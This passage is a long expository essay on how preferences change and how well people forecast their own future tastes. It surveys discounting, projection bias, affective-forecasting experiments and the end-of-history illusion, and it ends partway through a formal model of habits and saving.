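# Predicting and indulging changing preferences, and which future self an adviser should serve

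## What it means for a preference to change

People's tastes and values change over a lifetime, a year and sometimes an afternoon, and many choices take effect only after the change. Economists and psychologists study how well people predict their later wants and how they act on those predictions. Philosophers ask how much those later wants should count.

Someone planning a summer holiday in winter has to predict what she will want in July and decide whether to choose for that preference. In January a hot beach looks very attractive. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) open *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* with this case and suggest that people who plan this way may pick places that are too warm, because they know that July will change their tastes but underestimate by how much. They call this projection bias. For a holiday, it seems easy to decide that she should choose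 for her July tastes. In *Predicting Hunger*, an experiment on choosing snacks in advance, Read and van Leeuwen assume that the preferences that matter are the ones a person will have when the snack arrives. Other choices are much harder. A student may expect a career in finance to make her care chiefly about money, and see that as a reason to stay out of finance rather than as a future taste to provide for.

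### Preference, utility and discounting

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023), a philosophical introduction to the topic, treats it as a state of mind that guides choice. Many economists instead use the word to describe behaviour. On this "revealed preference" view, someone prefers A to B exactly when she never picks B while A is available. Strohmaier and Messerli object that a preference that merely redescribes choices cannot explain them. The mental reading also suits this subject better, because a person can want something different for months before any choice shows it. Here, "self" means the person at one time, with the preferences they have then, and does not imply that anyone is literally several people.

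Utility represents such rankings with numbers, so that A has a higher number than B exactly when the person prefers A to B. For choices over time, economists start from instantaneous utility, a number for how good consumption is for a person at one moment. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin write it u(c, s), where c is consumption and s is the state that determines the person's tastes. They count any experience that affects well-being at that moment as consumption, including illness and noise, and the state can be anything from a passing mood to an addiction. Suppose that for the traveller u(beach, cold) = 9 and u(lake, cold) = 6, while u(beach, hot) = 5 and u(lake, hot) = 8. She prefers the beach in January's cold state and the lake in July's hot state.

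To compare outcomes at different dates, economists add up the instantaneous utilities after shrinking the later ones. Paul Samuelson proposed this "discounted utility" model in 1937. With two periods it reads:

U = u(c₁, s₁) + u(c₂, s₂) / (1 + ρ)

The discount rate ρ sets how much less a unit of utility counts if it comes one period later. If ρ is 0.25 and July is one period away, a lake holiday worth 8 in July counts for 6.4 in January. Adding such numbers makes sense only if their sizes mean something, so the model needs more than a ranking. Samuelson's own version had no s. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that users of the model often assume, for convenience, that the same activity yields the same utility in every period, although most economists would grant that this is not sensible in many situations.

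A change of taste can make the traveller switch between the lake and the beach because it alters the utility function u. No discount rate could do this, because discounting shrinks the value of both July options by the same factor, the lake from 8 to 6.4 and the beach from 5 to 4.

Changing tastes and time preference are easy to confuse in data. A skier might count next year's utility in full, so that her ρ is zero, but expect a trip worth 10 to her now to be worth 8 next year because her taste for skiing will fade. She will give up four trips this year only for at least five next year. An observer who assumes her tastes are constant will conclude that she discounts the future at 25 percent. Frederick and colleagues therefore use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including changing tastes, and reserve "time preference" for wanting utility sooner rather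 than later.

The constant discount rate is also an idealisation. It implies that a person's ranking of two dated options doesn't change as the dates approach, but people sometimes reverse their ranking without learning anything new, which economists call time inconsistency. According to the economists Ericson and Laibson, researchers now ask only which models best explain departures from the constant-rate model, and no longer whether it is accurate.

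### Learning a fact, discovering a taste, changing one's mind

A traveller who decides against the beach after reading that the sea there is polluted has changed her plans and, in a loose sense, her preferences, but she wanted a clean swim all along. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a person who is indifferent between two lottery tickets. The person will strongly prefer the left one after learning that it has won, but the wish for a winning ticket is the same as before. The researchers call the preference for the left ticket *derived*, because another preference, together with a belief, grounds and justifies it. A preference is *fundamental* when no other preference grounds and justifies it in this way. The kind of preference change that causes trouble for planning is a change in fundamental preferences, meaning what someone wants for its own sake.

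The arrival of new information is not a reliable test for this. In another of Strohmaier and Messerli's examples, an outgoing person gets a letter with news of a death and loses all taste for company. The letter contains information, but nothing in it gives her a reason, by her earlier standards, to think less of parties, and her taste for them doesn't change because of anything else she wanted.

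Chapman and Gneezy (2024), who ask whether changing what people do can change what motivates them, distinguish preference discovery, acquired taste and habit formation. Someone who loves the first oyster she eats may have discovered a preference she had for years. Someone who dislikes coffee for a month and then grows fond of it has acquired a taste. Habit, they say, can raise motivation without necessarily changing preferences, as when a man goes to the gym on Tuesdays because he always does.

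All of these changes look alike from outside, because in each the person starts doing more of something. The change is discovery if she would have liked the thing had she tried it a year earlier, and acquisition if she would not have, but an observer can rarely find out which. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), an economics paper, makes the distinction even less clear. It treats the value a consumer puts on things as learned from experience, and fixed tastes as the special case in which the learning has settled.

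### Are tastes really stable?

In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker denied that fundamental preferences change. They proposed treating tastes as constant over time and the same in everyone, and explaining differences in behaviour by differences in people's circumstances.

Defenders of the view that underlying preferences stay fixed apply it even to addiction, which looks like their hardest case. As Strohmaier and Messerli reconstruct the argument, the heroin user wants euphoria, and heroin is an input for producing it. Consuming euphoria now runs down a stock of "euphoria capital", so the same euphoria takes more heroin next time. If her demand for euphoria hardly falls as its cost rises, she takes more and more heroin while her underlying preference stays the same. They explain fashion in a similar way. People still want social distinction, but shoulder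 pads stop supplying it once they are no longer new.

Stigler and Becker may be making the strong claim that tastes are in fact stable, or only the weaker claim that explanations are better when they hold tastes stable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), a computer science paper with a long survey of the economics, quotes Till Grüne-Yanoff and Sven Ove Hansson on this distinction.

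Strohmaier and Messerli argue that if preferences are states of mind, they are realised in the nervous system. Heroin interferes with the nervous system, sometimes so heavily that it would be surprising if every fundamental preference stayed the same. Growing up and pregnancy plausibly change preferences in the same way. Anyone who models these cases with fixed tastes needs to explain why these changes to the nervous system leave preferences unchanged, and Stigler and Becker do not explain this.

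The heroin story needs euphoria, a capital stock and a particular shape of demand, so it lacks the simplicity that is supposed to make explanations with fixed preferences better. More generally, any change of taste can be treated as new information about a fixed want if the options are described finely enough, for example as "a jacket that sets me apart this season" rather than "a jacket". The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whom Strohmaier and Messerli follow on this, object that this method credits people with beliefs and preferences over more finely described options than a human mind plausibly holds.

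Strohmaier and Messerli concede that it is too easy to explain any puzzle by inventing a new taste, and that someone who says only that tastes in jackets changed would miss the role of social distinction.

Drugs and adolescence provide good enough counterexamples to refute a claim about all tastes. They don't show how common fundamental change is, and spending records only partly settle that question. *It's complicated* (2026) uses household panels to test whether preferences are stable between single life and life in a couple. In one panel, with 605 couples and 463 singles in the years shown, the test firmly rejects stability. In a Russian panel it does not, with p-values of 0.138 and 0.112 for two sets of years. Some of these non-rejections come from periods when prices moved too little for the test to detect a violation. The rejections depend on the assumption that choices among the goods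 studied can be analysed separately from the rest of the household's budget.

### What changes them

On the sources of preference change, Frederick and colleagues refer readers to "Predicting and Indulging Changing Preferences", a chapter by George Loewenstein and Erik Angner in the 2003 volume *Time and Decision*. Carroll and colleagues credit the volume with a list of seven sources: habit formation, satiation, visceral factors (bodily states such as hunger), maturation, conditioning, social influence and motivated taste change.

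Past consumption creates both habit, which makes the next helping worth more, and satiation, which makes it worth less. A person who has drunk coffee every morning for a year gains more from tomorrow's cup, and misses it more, than she did at the start. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* illustrates satiation with a second trip to Hawaii, which may seem less attractive to someone who went last year, and adds that the effect wears off faster for some goods than others. Redden, in *Desire over Time*, holds that satiation occurs for virtually every experience, and concludes that a word like "chocoholic" describes a passing level of desire better than a lasting trait.

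Bodily states change preferences faster. A hungry office worker may want crisps more than an apple late in the afternoon, but be content with the apple after a meal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that hunger and arousal also alter how impatient people are and how they judge risks. Maturation changes preferences more slowly and mostly in one direction. A child who wants to be a firefighter may prefer tax accountancy as an adult. According to the same review, novelty, social approval and short-term outcomes become more important in adolescence.

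Conditioning ties a want to a cue. Someone who has eaten popcorn at a hundred films will want it when the lights go down, even straight after dinner. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) divides social influence into what most people do and what most people approve of. A newcomer to an office may take up running because her colleagues run, or because they admire runners. At first this may be a derived preference, meaning that she wants to run only in order to fit in. If she would carry on after moving to an office where nobody runs or admires runners, the influence has changed what she wants for its own sake.

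In motivated change, a person has something to gain from wanting something different. After the traveller chooses the lake over the beach, she may come to like lakes more, which spares her some regret. *Constructive Alignment* says this kind of change happens mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Part of the change may be inference, in which she concludes that she must like lakes because she chose one.

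Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in the working paper that preceded their article, separate preference changes that depend on a person's earlier choices, such as drug addiction, from those that happen regardless, such as changes due to ageing. The traveller cannot stop July from being hot, but when she decides whether to smoke a first cigarette, she also decides whether her future self will crave one.

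Not everything on the list is clearly a change of preference. Carroll and colleagues find it debatable whether someone's preferences have changed when they do not want breakfast just after eating it. Frederick and colleagues would describe habit formation as an effect of past consumption on present utility, not as a new utility function. The notation u(c, s) allows either description. The traveller, who prefers lakes in the heat and beaches in the cold, has one constant ranking if the state counts as part of the option, but her ranking reverses with the weather if the state counts as part of her.

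A more useful question is whether the earlier self accepts the later ranking. In January the traveller will readily agree that the lake is the better place for a hot July, if someone reminds her of the heat. Her only difficulty is forecasting. A non-smoker who foresees a craving may not agree that satisfying it would be good for her. Besides forecasting, she has to decide which of two conflicting rankings she should follow.

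### Predicted, decision and experienced utility

Suppose the traveller allows for the July heat, but not enough. Her predicted utilities are 8 for the beach and 6.5 for the lake. She books the beach, and an economist who sees the booking infers that the beach has the higher decision utility, the utility that a person's choices reveal. In July the beach's experienced utility turns out to be 5, while the lake's would have been 8.

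In the model of Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, people choose whatever they predict will be best, so decision utility follows predicted utility and any mistake lies in the forecast. But the traveller might correctly predict how she will feel in July and still book the beach, on impulse or because an advertisement caught her at a weak moment. Her booking would look the same whether or not her forecast was wrong, but a better forecast would help her only if it was. Behaviour alone reveals decision utility, but to learn predicted and experienced utility, an investigator usually has to ask people before and after the experience.

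*Predicting Future Feelings* illustrates the difficulty with a Beach Boys song in which a teenager longs for the bliss of marrying his sweetheart, but his parents stand in the way. They may know something about his future preferences that he does not. If he married her, the wedding would be good evidence of what he wanted that day, but not of whether he or his parents had made the better forecast.

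## How accurately people predict their own later preferences

To check the traveller's January forecast, someone has to record it and then ask her in July how she likes the beach. Psychologists and economists have made this kind of comparison with yogurt, coffee mugs, kidney transplants and lost elections. In most of these studies, people correctly predicted whether they would like something but were often wrong about how much or for how long. However, accounting for how the researchers asked their questions reduces some of the best-known errors.

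### Ways of checking a prediction

In a longitudinal study, the same people make a prediction and later report what happened. In *Wouldn't It Be Nice?*, Loewenstein and Schkade (1997) consider this the best design in most cases and illustrate it with expectant parents. Before the birth, the parents predict how happy they will be on the child's first birthday, on a scale from 0 to 100. On that day they rate their actual happiness, and the researcher calculates each parent's error. But making a prediction may affect the later answer. A mother who predicted constant happiness may feel worse about a mixed year than she otherwise would have, or she may repeat her old number instead of thinking about the question again. Longitudinal studies also don't suit unexpected events or changes that take decades.

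A separate problem is that the meaning of the rating scale can change. Suppose a father says 70 out of 100 before the birth and 70 again a year later. If the year included the happiest days of his life, 100 now stands for something better than he could imagine before, so the second 70 stands for more happiness than the first.

A between-group study takes predictions from one group of people and reports from another, so making a prediction can't influence anyone's report. But the researcher learns only the average error, needs more people to detect it, and has to assume that the two groups are alike. That assumption is safe when a coin toss decides who gets a mug, but much less safe when one group has kidney failure and the other is healthy.

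Retrospective studies ask people afterwards what they had expected. Peter Suedfeld and colleagues did this with prisoners in solitary confinement, several of whom remembered fearing a mental or physical collapse, which generally did not happen. Such memories are poor evidence because people who know how something turned out tend to believe they expected it all along. Here, though, that tendency would have made the remembered fears milder, and the prisoners still recalled being too pessimistic.

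Choices can also show differences that ratings don't. Daniel Read and George Loewenstein offered people $1, $3 or $5 to hold a hand in ice water for one, three or five minutes. Some had just tried the water, some had tried it a week earlier and some had never tried it. Loewenstein and Schkade report that the groups' ratings of the pain did not differ significantly. But the people who had never felt it were the most willing to take the money, and those who had just felt it were the least willing.

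### Yogurt, snacks and mugs

Around 1990, Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell had people eat a portion of ice cream or plain yogurt on eight consecutive days while listening to music. Participants predicted at the start how their enjoyment would change, then rated each session. Those who ate ice cream expected to tire of it, and did. Those who ate yogurt also expected to like it less over time, but they came to like it more, or at least to dislike it less. Across individuals, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was near zero, which Loewenstein and Schkade consider the most striking finding.

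Random variation in daily ratings would push such a correlation towards zero even if people had some insight into their tastes, but it would not explain why the yogurt eaters as a group mispredicted the direction of the change.

Itamar Simonson let students choose among six kinds of snack for three successive class meetings. Students who chose all three snacks on the first day picked more variety than students who chose each snack on the day they ate it. Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment, ruled out several artefacts, and found that students who had chosen in advance regretted switching snacks in the second and third weeks. The likely explanation is that people know they get bored with a food they eat repeatedly, and expect the same boredom even when a week between servings gives them time to recover.

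The students might instead have varied their choices as insurance because they weren't sure what they would want, but one of Read and Loewenstein's results counts against this. They first asked some students what they would choose if they had to eat all three snacks at once, which drew attention to the gaps between classes. This shrank the difference between advance and same-day choices. That reminder should weaken a mistaken belief about boredom, but it doesn't make anyone surer of their future tastes.

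These students expected their tastes to change more than they did, whereas projection bias means expecting too little change. Loewenstein and colleagues write that virtually all the evidence they know of is consistent with projection bias, except possibly people's growing irritation at noise. The snack and yogurt experiments are harder to reconcile with projection bias.

The mug experiments fit much better. They depend on the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more once one owns it. This effect appears within minutes, so Loewenstein and Adler (1995) could test predictions in a single class for *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*. They held up a mug with the school's logo and asked about half of the students to imagine owning it. These students filled in a form with 40 lines, with amounts from 25 cents to $10, marking on each line whether they would keep the mug or trade it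 for the money. Then everyone received a mug and filled in a similar form for a real trade.

At Carnegie Mellon University, the students predicted on average that they would sell the mug for $3.73, but once they had it they asked for $5.40. Students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46. At the University of Pittsburgh, where the mug was different, the figures were $3.27, $4.56 and $4.98. Students who had made a prediction asked for less than those who had not, which suggests that they stayed close to their first answer, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

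Nothing was at stake in the predictions, so perhaps the students hadn't thought hard about them. In a second experiment, with 106 executive students at Northwestern University, half set a binding selling price for a mug before a coin toss decided whether they would get one. They asked for $4.16. Students who already had a mug asked for $5.96, while students without one valued it at $4.05. Owning the mug raised its value by $1.91, and the students waiting for the toss failed to predict $1.80 of this increase, or 94 percent. After the toss, 17 of the 34 winners wished they had set a higher price and three wished they had set a lower one.

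Rating scales can't explain these results, because the answers were in dollars, and chance decided who got a mug in the second experiment. What the students failed to foresee is less clear. Loewenstein and Adler mention an unpublished experiment in which people who received an object did not rank it higher among other objects, but became attached to it when they had to consider exchanging it. The students may have underestimated how much they would mind giving up the mug, rather than how much they would like it.

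### Hunger and other bodily states

People might predict badly with mugs because they rarely have to sell something they have just been given. They have far more practice with hunger. Read and van Leeuwen offered employees at banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be eaten a week later. The employees could choose fruit or a less healthy snack, such as crisps or a chocolate bar. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The experimenters also told them at which of these two times the snack would arrive. The analysis covers 200 people, 50 for each combination of choosing time and arrival time. The percentages who chose an unhealthy snack in advance were as follows.

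| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

The counts elsewhere in the paper imply 44 and 54 percent for the two mixed groups, but this makes no difference to the argument.

Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people who choose a snack in the same state in which they will eat it choose what they really want in that state. On that assumption, hunger raises demand for unhealthy snacks from 26% to 78%, an increase of 52 percentage points. People who had just had lunch allowed for 30 of those points when they chose for a hungry afternoon, and hungry people allowed for 36 when they chose for a time after lunch. Both groups knew their appetite would change but underestimated the effect.

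When the experimenters brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again. Most of those who had planned to eat fruit changed their minds, including 82 percent of those who were now hungry, and almost nobody switched the other way. By the paper's counts, of the 50 people who had chosen while hungry for a time after lunch, 22 had planned to eat an unhealthy snack, but 41 took one. Compared with what they eventually took, these people had ordered too little junk food, not too much.

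Read and van Leeuwen argue that the switch was not a forecasting error, because people who were hungry on both occasions also switched, although they could judge their future hunger from their present hunger. The experimenters think these people planned to show more self-control next week than they were willing to show now. They therefore measure the forecasting error only by comparing advance choices with each other. This is reasonable, but the size of the error then depends on treating the matched groups' advance choices as their true preferences. The experimenters also varied the time of day rather than hunger itself, so late-afternoon tiredness may have contributed.

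Experience doesn't always help people predict whether they will want pain relief. In a study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski, most pregnant women said they wanted to give birth without anaesthesia and then changed their minds during labour, including women who had given birth before. Loewenstein and Schkade also cite a survey of high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day. Only 15 percent thought they might be smoking in five years, but 43 percent were. Neither result necessarily shows that people mispredicted their feelings. A woman may predict the pain correctly and hope to bear it, and a young smoker may misjudge how hard it is to quit.

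People often overpredict pain when they are asked to rate it. Forty-four dental patients expected an average pain of 16.5 out of 100 and reported 9.0 after the appointment. The correlation between expected and reported pain was only 0.16. Loewenstein and Schkade note that the two studies they found in which people underpredicted pain, on childbirth and ice water, both measured behaviour rather than ratings.

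### Illness, tenure and other lasting changes

Healthy people tend to think serious illness is worse than patients say it is. David Sackett and George Torrance asked people to rate life on dialysis on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. People who were not patients predicted 0.39, while dialysis patients reported 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute such gaps to a failure to foresee that people adapt to new circumstances.

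Patients may use the scale differently from other people. Someone who has been on dialysis for two years may rate a tolerable week 0.8 because she now compares it with worse weeks rather than with her life before the illness. Jonathan Baron and colleagues tested this explanation by making the scales more precise, and the gap between patients' ratings and other people's grew.

Alternatively, healthy people may think only about the hours attached to a machine and forget the friends, meals and television that fill the rest of the week. Psychologists call this a focusing illusion. Peter Ubel, Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson tried several exercises to make people think about life more broadly, but these lowered healthy people's estimates, moving them further from what patients report. Getting people to think carefully about adaptation sometimes brought their predictions closer to patients'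 reports. This is fairly good evidence that healthy people mispredict partly because they neglect adaptation.

Selection is harder to rule out. People on dialysis differ from the general population in ways other than kidney disease, and the average excludes patients who have died or are too ill to answer. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel avoided comparing different groups by following people waiting for a kidney transplant, who predicted their quality of life a year later both with and without one. Patients overestimated the quality of life they later reported if they received a transplant, and underestimated it if they did not.

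Unfamiliarity can hardly explain the second error, because these people already knew what it was like to live without a transplant. They may have underestimated how well they would adjust to a longer wait. They may also have focused on the transplant as if nothing else would affect their year, which would explain both errors. Recipients may have judged their lives by a higher standard once they felt better, so their earlier and later ratings may not be comparable even though they came from the same people.

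Healthy people and patients also differ in the treatment they say they would accept. In one survey, 10 percent of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life, compared with 42 percent of current cancer patients. Loewenstein and Schkade think this is probably partly because healthy people mispredict what they would want, but they acknowledge that healthy people might foresee the change and still want their present wishes to prevail.

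To study a career setback, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues contacted everyone who had come up for tenure over ten years in the liberal arts college of a large university, along with assistant professors still awaiting a decision. The assistant professors expected tenure to make them much happier for the first five years, with the difference fading after that. But among those who already had their decision, people with and without tenure reported similar well-being even in the first five years.

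In the first five years, those denied tenure were happier than the assistant professors had expected to be in their place. The assistant professors also overestimated how happy getting tenure would make them, but this error was not statistically significant. Their predictions for the second five years showed neither error, so they had foreseen adaptation but thought it would take longer. The sample was small, and the unhappiest of those denied tenure may not have returned the questionnaire, which would make the rejected group look happier than it was.

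The famous study of lottery winners is weaker evidence about prediction than people sometimes suppose. Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 winners rated their happiness at an average of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for a comparison group and 2.96 for 29 people paralysed in accidents. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict these ratings, so the study shows a prediction error only if people would have expected larger differences, which is plausible.

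In some cases, focusing on one factor does explain the error. David Schkade and Kahneman found that students in California and the Midwest were equally satisfied with their lives, though Californians were much happier with their climate. Yet when students rated the well-being of someone like themselves in the other region, they predicted a large difference. They were right about the climate but overestimated how much it affected overall satisfaction.

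The questions researchers ask may also make people's predictions look less accurate than they are. In 1994, Gilbert's group asked voters leaving a Texas polling station how happy they would be if their candidate for governor lost. Supporters of Ann Richards expected to be much less happy if George W. Bush won, but a month after his victory they were as happy overall as before. Linda Levine and colleagues argue that much of the apparent error in such studies comes from the procedure, and that people can accurately predict how they will feel about an event. A voter might take the first question to be about the defeat, and a month later answer a question about her life in general. The tendency to overestimate how strong and lasting feelings will be is called "impact bias", and *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, a 2022 meta-analysis, treats the dispute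 over it as unresolved.

People can also expect to adapt when they won't. Neil Weinstein interviewed residents near a new stretch of highway 4 months and 16 months after it opened. The share who thought they would never adjust to the noise rose from 30 percent to 52 percent.

### The end-of-history illusion

The studies described so far concern a particular event or state, but Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked how much people expect to change over ten years of ordinary life. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme. About 80 percent of those in the main surveys were women.

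In one survey, 7,519 people completed a short personality questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to complete it again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. They compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life, such as the change 30-year-olds predicted and the change 40-year-olds remembered. Throughout the age range, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

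Two more surveys gave the same result for values, such as the importance of security or success, and for favourites, such as favourite music and best friend. In a smaller experiment, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform in the coming week. The researchers conclude that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes. The amounts are rough, because the experiment had only 170 participants and involved no actual tickets.

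Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the surveys relied on people's memories of themselves, which may not reflect how much they really changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address this with data on 3,808 American adults who took a personality test twice, about a decade apart. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.52, where a lower figure means more change. In the French sample, the correlation was 0.51 between current and remembered personality and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. These figures suggest that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

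This check is less convincing than it looks, partly because the Americans answered a different questionnaire. A person's score on any questionnaire also varies between sittings, even if the person hasn't changed. This variation lowers the correlation between two sittings ten years apart, so the Americans may have changed less than the figure of 0.52 suggests.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic objection, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move by 15 points over ten years, but has no idea in which direction. The prediction with the smallest expected error is 50, halfway between 35 and 65. The researchers would then record that she expects no change, although she expects a change of 15 points. When readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data, the illusion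 largely disappeared, although only some of the surveys could be reanalysed in this way.

The survey of favourites has a similar weakness. Suppose someone thinks that each of five favourites has a 40 percent chance of changing. She expects two changes, but if she has to say "same" or "different" for each one, her best answer is "same" five times. The participants had answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two categories for simplicity. The effect was −0.19 with two categories but only −0.06 on the original scale, which let people express doubt.

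One follow-up survey avoids Ellenberg's objection because its 1,163 respondents said only how much they had changed or would change "as a person", not in what ways. People again predicted less change than those ten years older remembered, but the survey did not measure actual change.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. The students rated their personality and values and predicted their later ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers. On average, remembered change fell short of actual change by 0.51 standard deviations, contrary to the worry that memory exaggerates change, and predicted change fell short by 0.72.

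The students were also too optimistic. In the year-long study, those whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points out of 100, but their ratings dropped by about 12. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a rise of nearly 8 points, and their ratings went up by about 13. Molouki and colleagues conclude that people do expect to change, but overlook the possibility of changing for the worse.

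Unreliable measurement may explain part of this result too. When a separate group answered the five-item personality questionnaire twice in two weeks, their two sets of scores correlated at about 0.80, although their personalities can hardly have changed much in that time. A ten-item questionnaire was more reliable, at 0.92, and it was the only measure that did not show the general pattern of underestimated change.

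The longest test concerns life satisfaction, which raises the same question although it is not a preference. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used a survey of 2,390 American adults who rated their lives from 0 to 10 in three waves about nine years apart. About 38 percent correctly predicted the amount of change, 26 percent expected too much and 36 percent too little. They concluded that the illusion does not describe most people.

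*Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) analysed the same survey and concluded the opposite, because the average size of the actual changes was larger than that of the predicted ones. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) confirmed this difference. People in its sample predicted an average change of 0.82 points and experienced one of 0.97. The two conclusions are compatible because more people expected too little change than too much, but neither group was a majority.

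People in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, while those in their seventies expected too much decline. Most of those who expected too little change had predicted none. Like Ellenberg's extravert, some of them may have been unsure whether life would get better or worse.

Expecting little change can also be correct. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, a 2022 study, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but did not expect this to continue. That roughly matches the usual course of development, in which openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age. The size of the illusion also varies between cultures. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found a larger gap between remembered and predicted change among Americans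 than among Japanese participants.

Personality keeps developing throughout life, but *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, published in July 2026, describes how economists and the public still tend to treat it as fixed. However, the evidence that people of every age underestimate how much they will change is much weaker than the size of the original surveys suggests. There is better support for the narrower claim that young adults expect too few changes for the worse.

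### Where predictions are good

People are usually right about whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, a 2020 study of eating, gives the example that most people can tell in advance whether they will find sushi delicious or disgusting. But people can overestimate how strong the feeling will be. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, a 2022 experiment on dividing money, people correctly expected to feel good if the other person accepted their offer and bad if the other person rejected it. On average, they predicted 6.94 for the good feeling and reported 6.34, and they predicted 6.01 for the bad feeling and reported 5.52.

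Predictions about familiar activities can be even more accurate. *"Worse than I anticipated" or "This isn't so bad"?*, also from 2020, compared how students expected to feel while studying with how they did feel. About two-thirds of the predictions were within half a point of the later rating, and students overestimated about as often as they underestimated. The correlation between expected and experienced positive feelings was 0.72, compared with nearly zero for yogurt, but the yogurt figure concerns changes in liking, which are harder to predict than the level of a feeling.

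Patients can also predict accurately how they will feel. Hilary Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues told 66 patients with cancer of the larynx what to expect from radiotherapy and asked them to predict how they would feel after four weeks. The patients' later ratings were very close to their predictions. Unlike the healthy people who imagined dialysis, these patients already had the disease, were predicting only a few weeks ahead and had been told what to expect.

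The published studies probably make people look worse at predicting than they are. Loewenstein and Schkade suspect that researchers mostly test predictions where they expect to find errors, rather than obvious ones, such as that an evening at the cinema will be better than one at the dentist. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* that several studies also concern specific and often rare events, such as election results. But even if large errors are uncommon, they can affect decisions that are hard to reverse, such as getting married or trying an addictive drug for the first time.

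People could correct such errors if they noticed them, but they tend to forget what they predicted and remember having expected whatever happened. They may also fail to see what their mistakes have in common, for example when they underestimate hunger on one occasion and curiosity on the next. People with chronic headaches have an advantage because they make the same prediction repeatedly. Stanley Rachman and a colleague found that these people predicted the intensity of their headaches fairly well, and expected more pain the next time if a headache had been worse than they predicted.

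## Projection bias, the formal model of underestimated change

In the snack and mug experiments, people adjusted their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough. Loewenstein and colleagues turned this pattern into an equation in which one number represents the size of the error. Economists can use the equation to work out how someone who makes this error will save, shop or take up smoking, and how her choices will differ from those of someone who forecasts correctly.

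### The equation

A person in state s′ today wants to know how much she will enjoy consuming c later, when her state will be s. Her predicted utility is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

The left side is her prediction, made in state s′, of her utility in state s. On the right side, u(c, s) is her actual utility in state s, and u(c, s′) is the utility the same consumption would give her if her tastes stayed as they are today. The number α, from 0 to 1, is the weight she puts on today's tastes, so a larger α means a stronger bias. She predicts correctly if α is 0, and expects to want in July exactly what she wants in January if α is 1.

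The traveller who predicted 8 for the beach and 6.5 for the lake has an α of 0.75. The beach will be worth 5 to her in the heat but would be worth 9 in the cold, so she predicts 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 9 = 8. For the lake, worth 8 in the heat and 6 in the cold, she predicts 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5. If her α were 0.5, she would predict 7 for both. With any smaller α she would book the lake, which is the better choice in the heat, even if she still underestimated how much she would enjoy it.

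When a choice spans many periods, the person adds up her predicted utilities, discounting the later ones, and picks the plan with the highest total. She is otherwise the rational planner of standard economics. She knows which states lie ahead and misjudges only how they will change her tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues also assume that she is unaware of her bias.

The equation does not describe how tastes change, so an economist has to supply a separate description for hunger, addiction or moods. The predictions are only as good as that description.

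### A rough value from the hunger experiment

The hunger experiment gives a rough estimate of α. Hunger raised demand for unhealthy snacks by 52 points. Hungry people choosing for a time after lunch allowed for only 36 of those points, and the 16 they missed give an α of 16/52 = 0.31. People who had just eaten and were choosing for an afternoon when they would be hungry allowed for 30 points, which gives an α of 22/52 = 0.42.

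These two fractions are an illustration, not an estimate by Loewenstein and colleagues. The equation describes utility, but the percentages measure choices, and the same rise in the appeal of crisps may not always lead the same number of people to choose them. With only 50 people in each group, the gap between 0.31 and 0.42 could easily be due to chance.

### Habits and saving

Someone who moves to a better flat soon gets used to it, and her old flat would now feel cramped. To study the effect of such habits on saving, Loewenstein and colleagues imagine a person who spreads a fixed income over several periods, without interest or discounting. Her state is a "habit stock", the level of consumption she is used to:

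sₜ = (1 − γ) sₜ₋₁ + γ cₜ₋₁

The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast she gets used to a new level of consumption. Her utility is v(cₜ − sₜ), so she enjoys only what she consumes above her habit, and each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

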